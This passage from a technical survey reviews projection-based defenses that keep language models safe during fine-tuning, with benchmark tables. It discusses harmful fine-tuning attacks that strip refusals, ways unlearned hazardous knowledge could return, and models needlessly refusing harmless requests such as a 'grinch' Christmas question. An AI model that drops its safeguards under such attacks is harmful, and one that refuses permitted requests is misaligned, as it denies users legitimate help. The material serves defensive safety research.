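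If h lies entirely in the harmful span, s is zero, and so is the derivative of sh. A harmful training example then sends no gradient to the earlier layers. But the output is also zero, so no later component can recover h. If s is small and positive, h can be recovered, but a function followed by its exact inverse passes gradients through unchanged. So the blocking seems to come from a separate rule. In practice, Huang and colleagues stop the gradient whenever a ratio measuring how much of h lies outside the harmful span falls below a threshold calibrated on harmful data.

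Huang and colleagues' threshold can be inspected, unlike GuardSpace's. While calibrating it, they found that harmful examples drawn from the same source but left out of the sample tended to have lower ratios than safe examples, though the separation wasn't clean. This is direct evidence for the assumption both methods share, that unfamiliar harmful prompts use mostly the same directions as the sampled ones. Attack success after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the trade-off between safety and usefulness was clearer with unsafe examples from BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first use of null-space methods to defend against fine-tuning, although the GuardSpace preprint came out ten months earlier.

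### Easy tasks and needless refusals

GuardSpace's five test models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the tasks are easy. The original Llama 2 scored 26.3% on two-label sentiment classification, where guessing gives 50%. It was evidently not answering in the expected format, which fine-tuning then taught it. This task accounts for more than half of GuardSpace's average gain of 29.7 points over the original model. The math task is a better test of whether a projected adapter can learn something difficult, but the score of 28% is far below the 88.2% that Kwon and colleagues found for an unedited Qwen3 (8B). The most convincing evidence of learning is Llama 3.1's improvement from 57.4% to 73.8%.

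Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model turns down harmless requests. They show three borderline requests, including one about flying a drone into someone's yard, and judge GuardSpace's answers appropriate. They also list as a success a reply to "How can I be a grinch this Christmas?" that begins "I cannot fulfill your request" and goes on to recommend positivity and kindness. The harmfulness score counts this reply as safe, but most users would call it a needless refusal. The refusal may well come from the original chat model, since a projector that preserves that model's responses to alarming words also preserves its excessive caution. Running a test such as XSTest before and after fine-tuning would show whether GuardSpace makes a model more cautious.

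## Making a model safer while sparing its other abilities: NSPO, toxicity edits and unlearning

GuardSpace protects a model's refusals while the model learns a new task. Other methods change how the model responds to harmful or toxic text while protecting ordinary abilities such as math, programming and conversation. Safety training often weakens these abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that training the chat version of Llama 3 (8B) to prefer answers that experts had labeled safe lowered its accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 75.44% to 62.55%.

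### NSPO: safety training in the null space of general ability

The same paper introduces NSPO, a version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a scorer rates each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. NSPO uses the safety classifier Llama-Guard-4-12B as its scorer. Its prompts come from about 11,000 examples, or 40%, of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of expert-rated answers.

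Standard GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from the answers it gave before training. The NSPO team dropped this penalty, because it pulls the model back toward its less safe starting point, and used a projector instead:

1. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, math and code through the model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of K.
2. They form the projector P from the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005.
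3. At each training step they replace the gradient G of each weight matrix by GP.

As with GuardSpace, the projected gradient depends only on the part of each token's input vector that the sample doesn't use. This part is probably small for harmful requests, because they share most of their vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones. The weights then have to move further to change the output by a given amount.

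The team's plots are consistent with this. NSPO shifted the weights more than GRPO did, but it shifted the internal vectors for general prompts less than GRPO without its penalty did. The plots are weak evidence, though, because they were made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and doesn't preserve distances.

The NSPO paper proves three things about its projection. It leaves WK unchanged, it never makes the gradient larger, and a small enough step along the projected gradient doesn't increase the safety loss. The last proof uses the same inner-product argument as Adam-NSCL and doesn't show how much progress remains after projection. The paper infers from the first result that a projected step leaves general capabilities intact, but the algebra doesn't establish this, just as it doesn't establish AlphaEdit's broader claim. The proof also treats the optimizer's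 step as the projected gradient itself.

### How NSPO compared with other safety training

The team started from two chat models that already had safety training and compared NSPO with methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), W-DOOR and BFPO. DPO trains on pairs of answers where one is marked as better, and the version in the table uses safety labels. W-DOOR trains the model on refusals and makes harmful answers less likely, while BFPO learns from preferences that combine safety and helpfulness. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns give the share of harmful answers to each benchmark's harmful requests. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, an older model.

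| Model and method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), before | 7.50% | 34.15% | 63.79% | 75.44% | 96.15% |
| DPO, safety labels | 5.67% | 14.83% | 57.78% | 62.55% | 93.60% |
| W-DOOR | 2.81% | 30.46% | 62.50% | 71.11% | 91.61% |
| BFPO | 4.16% | 29.73% | 63.98% | 78.32% | 97.20% |
| NSPO | 0.18% | 16.81% | 63.64% | 76.42% | 93.23% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), before | 13.83% | 41.88% | 71.71% | 81.65% | 94.35% |
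| DPO, safety labels | 18.33% | 40.91% | 71.35% | 80.67% | 94.47% |
| W-DOOR | 0.51% | 15.00% | 70.25% | 57.85% | 75.96% |
| BFPO | 11.33% | 34.31% | 71.72% | 83.85% | 95.22% |
| NSPO | 0.50% | 19.54% | 71.74% | 81.96% | 94.33% |

NSPO is the only method in the table that made both models much safer on both collections and kept their math and exam scores. W-DOOR made Qwen2.5 about as safe as NSPO did, but lowered its GSM8K score by 24 points. BFPO preserved abilities slightly better than NSPO, but it also trained on helpfulness data, and its models still answered about 30% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

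The methods differ in much more than the projector, since NSPO trains on fresh answers with a classifier's rewards and the others mostly learn from fixed pairs. The team's comparison of three versions of GRPO tests the projector more fairly. Without the drift penalty, GRPO made the models safe but clearly worse at general tasks. With the penalty, it kept their abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which is GRPO with the projector in place of the penalty, did well on both safety and general tasks. The projector also added little training time. On Llama 3, a training step took 84.8 seconds with the projector, 108.5 with the penalty, and 81.2 with neither.

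On Qwen2.5, the data and threshold used to build the projector P had little effect on GSM8K accuracy. Accuracy was between 82.9% and 83.4% whether the team built P from code, common-sense instructions, math or a mixture. With thresholds of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05, it was 82.2%, 81.2% and 82.0%. The team recommends the mixture and a moderate threshold, but these differences are too small to support either choice.

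Code alone protected math surprisingly well, given that in Kwon and colleagues' experiments the choice of text decided whether Qwen3 could still do math after editing. NSPO may change the weights less than thousands of fact edits do, or code and instructions may use more of the directions that math needs than Wikipedia does. Running NSPO with a random projector of the same rank would show whether the choice of directions matters.

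A bigger gap is over-refusal. Llama Guard's reward measures only safety, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Only the projector discourages this, and its sample contains ordinary instructions, math and code, but no harmless requests that sound dangerous. The appendix includes the judging instructions for OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, but the paper reports no scores on it. Extra caution might partly explain the fall in Llama 3's AlpacaEval score, the largest loss of ability in the NSPO results.

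### DNAlign: projecting a signal instead of an update

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model as it generates text. Before each token, it adds a control vector u to the last layer's output vector o, and it adjusts the stored results of the attention layers in the same way. A small network, trained to predict how a reward model will rate the finished answer, supplies the direction. Starting from the current state, DNAlign takes up to 100 small steps that raise the predicted rating, with a penalty on the size of u.

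The projector is meant to keep this from damaging harmless answers. Dang and colleagues compute the final-layer vector of each of 20,000 harmless prompts from SHP, a dataset of everyday questions with ranked answers. The strongest directions of these vectors become the columns of a matrix U, and the projector P = I − UUᵀ removes those directions from the signal.

This is a weaker kind of protection than projecting a weight update, because DNAlign adds its signal to every vector, including the protected ones. If M is the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token, the scores become

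M(o + Pu) = Mo + MPu

and the shift MPu is generally not zero, even if o is one of the protected vectors. For example, with protected vectors (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), the projected signal (0,0,1) turns (1,0,0) into (1,0,1). The component along the protected directions stays the same, as in SaLoRA, but the model's answer can change. Dang and colleagues nevertheless state that the signal can't alter how the model represents harmless content. Harmless answers stay the same only if the signal happens to be small for them.

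DNAlign's results suggest that it doesn't preserve the model's answers to harmless prompts. On six datasets of these prompts, it raised the average rating by as much as 81.9%, so the answers must have changed, though perhaps for the better.

The main baseline for DNAlign is RE-Control, which also optimizes a signal while the model generates text but doesn't project it. Ratings come from UltraRM-13B, the reward model also used to train DNAlign's small network. A second language model scored each answer's quality from 1 to 10.

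| Model and prompts | Rating: unaltered | RE-Control | DNAlign | Quality: unaltered | RE-Control | DNAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF (mixed harmful and harmless) | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 5.36 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 6.33 | 6.50 | 6.97 |
| Qwen-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 7.15 | 7.25 | 7.38 |
| Qwen-7B, SHP | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 6.66 | 6.69 | 6.90 |

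DNAlign won every comparison in the table, but its lead was much smaller on the independent quality score than on the rating it was optimizing. A restricted signal can't reach a higher predicted rating than an unrestricted one. The projector may help by keeping the signal away from states where the small network's predictions are unreliable, or the two methods may differ in other settings.

Dang and colleagues also report gains of 137% on RealToxicityPrompts and 229% on ToxiGen. These percentages mean little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The other measures are word overlap with a reference answer and variety of phrasing, and neither would show whether the model had lost math ability or factual knowledge.

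Their test of sample size agrees with the earlier evidence that a preservation set needs more vectors than the layer has dimensions. Vicuna's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and each prompt supplies one vector. The projector's approximation error fluctuated with 500 to 3,000 prompts, reaching 2.92 at 3,000, but stayed near 0.01 from 5,000 prompts on. Steering also slows the model. Qwen-7B took 124 minutes instead of 51 to answer 1,000 prompts one at a time, but only 12.4 minutes instead of 10.6 in batches of ten.

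### ProFS: cutting toxic directions out of the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, reduce toxic text with a single edit and no training. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), finds the directions that make a layer's output toxic and deletes them from the weights. It needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The non-toxic sentences come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and a language model steered toward toxicity wrote the toxic counterparts.

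They assume that the vector for a toxic sentence is the sum of four parts: a multiple of an average vector μ that reflects frequent words, a toxic part, a part for the sentence's context, and noise. The non-toxic sentence has the same context part and no toxic part. At each layer, ProFS then does the following:

1. It subtracts the non-toxic vector of each pair from the toxic one, which cancels the shared context. The differences form the rows of a matrix T.
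2. It averages the non-toxic vectors to estimate μ, and removes the component along μ from every row of T.
3. It takes the k strongest directions of what remains as the toxic subspace. P_toxic is the projector onto them.
4. It replaces the second feed-forward matrix W by (I − P_toxic)W.

The second step is essential because the two sentences of a pair usually contain different amounts of μ. Suppose frequent words use the direction (1,0,0), toxicity uses (0,1,0) and context uses (0,0,1). A toxic sentence at (3,1,2) and its counterpart at (1,0,2) differ by (2,1,0). The context cancels, but the difference still points mostly along the frequent-word direction. Removing that component leaves (0,1,0), so the edit deletes only the second coordinate of the layer's output.

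Every toxic direction is perpendicular to μ after this step, so P_toxic μ = 0 and

μᵀ(I − P_toxic)W = μᵀW

The edit therefore keeps the component of the layer's output along μ the same for every input, but it preserves nothing else exactly. It uses no set of inputs whose outputs must stay the same, and it changes the layer's output wherever that output had a component along a toxic direction, whatever the text is about.

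Uppaal and colleagues edited the upper layers of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), using 500 pairs and k = 2. They prompted it with sentence beginnings that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48.00% | 29.70 |
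| DPO, 2,000 pairs | 36.36% | 29.86 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| ProFS without removing μ | 9.91% | 94.89 |

ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO with a quarter of the data, but it raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO barely changed it. Without the second step, the model had very low toxicity only because it wrote nonsense. DExperts, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, reached 13.87% toxicity but made the text less fluent. On four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS changed the average score on seven ability tests by at most 0.64 points, with the largest loss in Mistral, which fell from 64.23 to 63.59.

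Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS works almost as well when half the pairs have the wrong label. Swapping a pair only flips the sign of a row of T, which leaves the strongest directions unchanged. These directions therefore don't show which side of a pair is toxic. ProFS deletes whatever differs most between the two sets of sentences, and here one set is Wikipedia prose and the other is machine-written text.

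When they translated GPT-2's directions into words, the first two corresponded to swearwords, but the third and fourth corresponded to words such as "disclaimer" and "nation". Using only the first two directions avoids these words. For the larger models they used ten directions, chosen by cross-validation, some of which may be unrelated to toxicity. They acknowledge that a poor choice of directions can badly damage a model.

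### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, rather than teach it to refuse. A developer supplies a forget set of texts about the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that represents everything else. The usual benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which, according to *ICCU* (2026), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A successful method lowers WMDP accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged. Many papers also use TOFU, in which the model must forget facts about invented authors.

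Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply AlphaEdit's algebra to unlearning in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. Their method, UUE, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward part of selected blocks. The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially leaves the outputs unchanged. They build the projector P from the feed-forward outputs on the retain set, which combines general text with harmless text close to the forbidden topic, such as ordinary academic biology.

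AlphaEdit needs a new output for each edited fact, but unlearning has no obvious replacement answer. For each token vector h in the forget set, UUE finds a small change that makes the original answer more likely. The changed vector is a, and UUE then pushes the output toward −a, the opposite point. For a single token, the update to the inserted matrix is

E = −(h + a)(Ph)ᵀ / (‖Ph‖² + λ)

This is AlphaEdit's formula for one fact, with −a as the new value and λ in place of α, so it has the same limits. UUE can't change the output for a vector inside the retained span, and a vector mostly inside it requires a large update. The update is larger still because a is usually close to h, so the output has to move by about twice its own length. Large updates also leak more, so the conflict between unlearning and retention is greatest where the vectors for hazardous and harmless biology are most similar.

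They report that UUE clearly outperformed existing methods on TOFU and WMDP. They also present it as an advantage that a developer can remove the inserted matrix and recover the original model. If the weights are public, this is a drawback for hazardous knowledge, because anyone could remove the matrix. The developer could prevent that by multiplying the matrix into the feed-forward weights before release.

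In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a LoRA adapter of the form BAP, where P removes the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmless examples. Their method, NSRU, does specify a replacement answer. Another language model writes a safe response to each forbidden question in advance, which explains why the question is off limits and then politely offers another topic. The training loss makes this response more likely and the original answer less likely.

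The loss also has a third term that rewards correct answers on the retain set. As in BetaEdit, the projector alone was apparently not enough, because both the projector and the retention term contributed in ablation tests.

On WMDP, NSRU kept accuracy near random guessing while preserving MMLU accuracy, both overall and in the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Low WMDP accuracy after this training doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge, because a model that has learned to decline a topic may also do badly on multiple-choice questions about it.

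Knowledge that a model seemed to have lost often returns after further fine-tuning, according to the review of earlier work in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). The relearning studies it cites date from 2024, before UUE and NSRU, so they don't show whether knowledge also returns after unlearning with null-space methods. Ju and colleagues' robustness checks varied the prompt wording and training settings.

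### Protected text and tested text

These methods all protect a sample, so one would expect abilities near the sample to survive and others to suffer. The results of NSPO, DNAlign and ProFS allow a rough check, because each team tested its models both on text like the protected sample and on other text.

| Method | Protected | Change on similar text | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPO, Llama 3 | Inputs on 1,000 common-sense, math and code examples | GSM8K: 75.44% to 76.42%; AlpacaEval: 96.15% to 93.23% | MMLU: 63.79% to 63.64%; SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions: 23.18% to 22.47% |
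| DNAlign | Final vectors of 20,000 SHP prompts | Vicuna's quality on SHP: 6.33 to 6.97 | Qwen's quality on six harmless datasets: slightly lower on some |
| ProFS | Average vector of non-toxic WikiText-2 sentences | GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2: 29.70 to 32.50 | Mistral's average on seven ability tests: 64.23 to 63.59 |

Only DNAlign fits the expectation, and it has the weakest guarantee of the three. NSPO's largest loss was on AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from the same research project as the common-sense examples in NSPO's sample. This may be because AlpacaEval compares whole answers, so a small change in style or caution can lose a comparison, whereas an exam score changes only if the model picks a different option. ProFS raised perplexity on the same corpus that supplied its protected average, which is unsurprising because it protects only one direction out of a thousand or so.

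Sparing other abilities is hardest in unlearning, because the abilities most at risk are the ones closest to what the developer wants to remove. An overall MMLU score can hide this damage, since only a few of the exam's 57 subjects touch on biology or computer security. Ju and colleagues' separate score for neighboring subjects is therefore a better test. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) used WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the target and only WikiText as the retain set, then tested math and truthfulness as well as MMLU.

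## The search for a separate safety subspace

Unlearning is hardest where hazardous and harmless knowledge use the same directions. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA are based on the assumption that refusals are easier to isolate, so developers can restrict updates in some safety-related directions and leave the rest free for the new task. Ponkshe et al. looked for such directions in five open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that none were specific to safety. But two other teams reported in 2026 that a small safety subspace exists and that developers can use it with almost no loss of other abilities.

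### Energy in the alignment difference

Ponkshe et al. start from the alignment difference V, which Safe LoRA also uses. For each weight matrix, they take the k strongest output directions of V as the columns of U and form L = UUᵀ. Fine-tuning the aligned model then changes the matrix by D, and they test the two parts of this change separately:

- W + LD keeps only the part that writes to V's top directions.
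- W + (I − L)D keeps only the rest.

The energy-kept ratio, ‖LD‖² / ‖D‖², measures how much of the change lies in the top directions. If L is an exact projector, this ratio is the square of the similarity that Safe LoRA compares with its threshold. A random quarter of the output directions keeps about a quarter of the energy, so an update is concentrated in the top quarter of V's directions only if they keep more than that.

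The team fine-tuned each model on 20,000 math problems from MetaMathQA and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions. For both updates, the energy kept by V's top k directions grew in proportion to k, and k random directions kept just as much. The harmful update is therefore not concentrated in V's top directions.

The top directions did have a larger effect on behavior. Each table cell gives GSM8K accuracy after the math training, then harmfulness after the harmful training. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 on AdvBench prompts. The random quarter consists of the top directions of a random matrix.

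| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter of directions | Top quarter of directions | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 13% / 2.80 | 17% / 3.05 | 21% / 3.29 | 36% / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 47% / 1.55 | 50% / 1.65 | 53% / 1.80 | 61% / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 61% / 1.47 | 63% / 1.50 | 64% / 1.71 | 72% / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.40 | 74% / 1.56 | 81% / 2.12 |
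| Llama 2 (7B) | 20% / 1.74 | 23% / 1.91 | 24% / 2.34 | 30% / 3.41 |

Ponkshe et al. conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, and so reflect general learning instead of safety. That fits the two smallest models, where the top quarter roughly doubled both effects, but it fits the three larger models less well. On Llama 2, a random quarter produced 10% of the full rise in harmfulness and the top quarter produced 36%. For math, the figures were 30% and 40%. On Qwen2.5 (7B), the top quarter didn't help math at all. The math comparison is coarse because accuracy rose by only 7 to 11 points in the larger models and the scores are whole percentages, but the top directions still seem to favor harmful learning in those models.

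Both readings weaken the case for Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of the adapter inside the alignment difference. That part does less harm than the whole update but more than a random part of the same size, so some of Safe LoRA's protection may come from shrinking the adapter. The finding is compatible with AsFT's observation that models tolerate large changes along V itself, because an update can affect the same output directions as V while responding to quite different inputs.

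### Removing the top directions

The second experiment is closer to what a defender wants. Ponkshe et al. fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data. On Llama 2, this raised math accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update in V's top directions. As they removed more, math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate.

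These trends come from plots. The scores printed with the plots rise with k, and the caption describes keeping the top directions, so the scores probably don't measure the effect of removing those directions. If they measure the effect of keeping them, the result varies by model. On Llama 2, the top quarter and a random quarter of directions gave the same accuracy (23%) and harmfulness (1.91). On Qwen2.5 (7B), both gave 75% accuracy, but harmfulness was 1.55 with the top quarter and 1.40 with the random quarter.

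Several checks support the main finding. On the two smaller Qwen models, the MMLU score barely changed under any projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor needless refusals can explain the lower harmfulness. Applying the projections to ten layers of Qwen2.5 (1.5B), one at a time, didn't separate safety from learning either. The results also held for a Llama 3.2 (1B) model that the team had trained for safety with DPO.

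A layer may be too coarse a unit. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) assesses the conflict between safety and general ability separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention. Mistral scored 53.46% on MMLU after safety training that was confined to the low-conflict heads and combined with a method that projects conflicting gradients. When the training was confined to the high-conflict heads, Mistral scored 51.43% with the projection and 27.78% without it. These results suggest that the overlap between safety and general ability is uneven across heads, though they don't identify a subspace that only safety uses.

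### Comparing the directions of different updates

A safety subspace might also lie outside V's top directions. To look for one, Ponkshe et al. compare updates with each other. For each of two updates, they take the strongest output directions that together hold a chosen share of its energy, as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. With k₁ and k₂ columns in a space of d dimensions, the mode subspace overlap is

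‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be large. In three dimensions, the plane spanned by (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) and the plane spanned by (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) overlap by 0.5, less than the 0.67 expected by chance.

Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions. Ponkshe et al. argue that if both worked through a safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair's. This pair did not have the most overlap in any layer of any model they tested. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the updates from math and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most.

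That comparison isn't quite fair. The math and harmful updates may resemble each other only because both come from short runs with the same starting model, optimizer and learning rate, while the alignment difference comes from the developer's own training. The team also made a purer safety update by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails. It overlapped more with the math update than with the harmful one, but these models had hardly learned to refuse. The safety-tuned Llama 2 had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model, so its update may contain little safety-related change.

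*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) also concludes that safety is unlikely to occupy separable subspaces. The reason it gives is that a model has to understand a harmful request before refusing it, and understanding it takes the same abilities as answering a harmless one.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

The fourth experiment compares activations, the internal vectors that prompts produce. Ponkshe et al. ran 5,000 prompts each from MATH (competition problems) and two harmful collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, through the aligned models and their fine-tuned versions, and recorded the vector at the last generated token in every layer. The strongest directions for math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions for the two harmful collections overlapped with each other. Results were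 similar when harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones replaced the math problems.

The team concludes from this that safety isn't linearly separable, but overlap between the strongest directions can't establish that. Suppose every harmful prompt has the vector (10,1) and every harmless prompt has (10,−1). The strongest directions of the two groups overlap by 0.96, yet the sign of the second coordinate always distinguishes them.

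Real models do separate harmful from harmless prompts. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a linear classifier fitted to clean models' activations could still tell them apart after a fine-tuning attack. On the Llama models, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 89% to nearly 100% of the time. But base models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well (91% to 94%, against 95% to 98% for their aligned versions), and a simple word count reached 83% to 85%. The separation therefore mostly reflects what the prompts are about, which a model learns in pre-training, and doesn't show that alignment created a separate subspace.

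Ponkshe et al. cite and accept earlier work in which removing a single direction from a model's activations stopped its refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In an appendix, they claim only that there is no stable subspace that encodes safety alone and that developers can edit without affecting other abilities. This claim is much weaker than the one about linear separability, and their evidence supports it better. It also leaves room for methods that define safety differently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), for example, builds its subspace mainly from the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, a difference that a comparison of the strongest directions can miss.

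### LSSF: restoring safety through a projected update

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, report a low-rank safety subspace that is isolated from a model's general abilities. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning:

1. They fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers. The reverse of the resulting change is the safety vector δ, a matrix for each layer.
2. They run 128 harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model, collect each layer's outputs, and take the strongest output directions. A measure based on entropy decides how many to keep.
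3. They build a projector L from these directions and add a multiple of Lδ to the model that has learned the new task.

SaLoRA finds its protected directions in nearly the same way, but it keeps the adapter out of them, while LSSF deliberately writes to them.

Their main evidence for isolation comes from Llama 3.1 (8B). They fine-tuned it on jailbreak prompts, which made it safer but damaged other abilities, and then added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model. DARE, another method in the table, deletes random entries of the weight change and scales up the rest. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

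| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Refusals on AdvBench | BBH | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87% | 68.29 | 81.65 | 82.79 | 69.14 |
| Whole safety change | 99% | 31.42 | 45.79 | 82.56 | 67.28 |
| DARE | 99% | 31.89 | 56.91 | 82.41 | 67.45 |
| Projected change | 99% | 68.20 | 82.42 | 83.78 | 69.18 |

The projection removed nearly all the damage and kept the gain in safety. It also worked after ordinary fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. When Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned this way on a question-classification task, it refused only 4% of the AdvBench prompts. After the repair it refused all of them, and its accuracy on the task was 64%, compared with 63% before. RESTA, which adds the safety vector without this projection, lowered accuracy to 25%.

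This is good evidence that a developer can separate one particular change into a helpful part and a damaging part, but not that the directions in L belong to safety alone. Adding Lδ changes the output at an input x by Lδx. If δx is close to zero on reasoning problems, their answers stay the same even if reasoning uses every direction in L. Zhou and colleagues never measure the overlap between their subspace and other abilities, and they assume the disputed point in their proof, that the part of δ that suppresses ability can't be among the strong directions. The subspace also isn't always small. At one setting, the shares of directions kept for two matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30%, so at least one matrix probably kept about a third or more of its directions. A random projector of the same rank would be a useful control because it would also shrink the change, which DARE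 doesn't do.

### SPF: safety gradients and task gradients

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradients at each training step instead of finished updates. It reports that safety gradients, which make refusals more likely, are concentrated in far fewer directions than gradients for other tasks. In Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the ten strongest directions held 85% to 90% of a safety gradient's energy, but only 32% to 48% for math and code gradients. The safety gradient often had a negative inner product with the math or code gradient, so a step that improved the task tended to weaken refusals.

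SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning) computes a safety gradient at every step from a single example, which pairs a question about bypassing safety checks with a one-line refusal. If the inner product of the safety gradient and the task gradient G is zero or positive, training proceeds as usual. If it is negative, SPF takes the top k output directions of the safety gradient as the columns of U and replaces G with G − UUᵀG. The next table shows percentages before fine-tuning, after plain fine-tuning and after SPF.

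| Model | Attack success after training on 100 harmful examples | GSM8K accuracy after training on math |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.5 / 95.5 / 1.9 | 76.7 / 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 23.6 / 98.5 / 24.0 | 28.5 / 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.1 / 98.8 / 12.4 | 70.6 / 80.9 / 80.9 |

When the training data mixed math with harmful examples, Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 97.4% after plain fine-tuning and zero after SPF, with nearly the same math accuracy. This looks like the selective removal that Ponkshe et al. couldn't achieve. The results may differ because of how each method chooses and applies the directions to remove. Ponkshe et al. take them from the alignment difference and apply them once, to the finished update. SPF takes them from the gradient of a refusal, updates them as the model changes, and intervenes only when that gradient conflicts with the fine-tuning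 gradient.

The low rank of safety gradients may not reveal much about safety, though. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are short and use much the same words, while worked math solutions are long and varied. The gradient for any short, repetitive answer might have equally low rank. Zhang and colleagues also report no test of needless refusals. Such a test is needed because SPF may have made Mistral more cautious in general. After math training with SPF, its attack success rate was 1.8%, far below its original 23.6%.

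They prove that the projection hardly slows learning if the safety directions are random with respect to the task gradient. In that case, removing k of r output directions slows convergence by a factor of r/(r − k), or about 1.002 for k = 10 and r = 4,096. But the frequent conflicts that motivate SPF are evidence that the safety and task gradients are systematically related, and Ponkshe et al. found above-chance overlaps between whole updates. The SPF experiments with different values of k also suggest that the assumption fails. Math accuracy held up for k between 10 and 20 but dropped noticeably when k was 100 or 1,000. Removing 100 random directions out of 4,096 would take away only 2.4% of the gradient's energy, which shouldn't cause a noticeable drop.

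### What overlap costs a projector built from inputs

Ponkshe et al. name SaLoRA among the defenses that assume a safety subspace, but SaLoRA doesn't use the alignment difference, so their weight experiments don't test it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests SaLoRA. After harmless fine-tuning, a small Llama 3 model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with plain LoRA. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, attack success was 94% to 96% with LoRA, and SaLoRA lowered it only to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

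The argument applies to GuardSpace only indirectly, because its projector P needs input directions that harmful inputs leave unused, rather than a subspace specific to safety. But if harmful and harmless inputs overlapped heavily, the model would have little room to learn the new task.

In the three-dimensional example with (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) protected, suppose two math inputs are (1,0,0.1) and (0,1,0.1). After projection, the adapter receives (0,0,0.1) for both, so it must change both outputs in the same way, even if the task requires different changes. An ordinary adapter receives the original inputs and could change each output differently. Projection is therefore predicted to lower accuracy or slow learning rather than weaken refusals.

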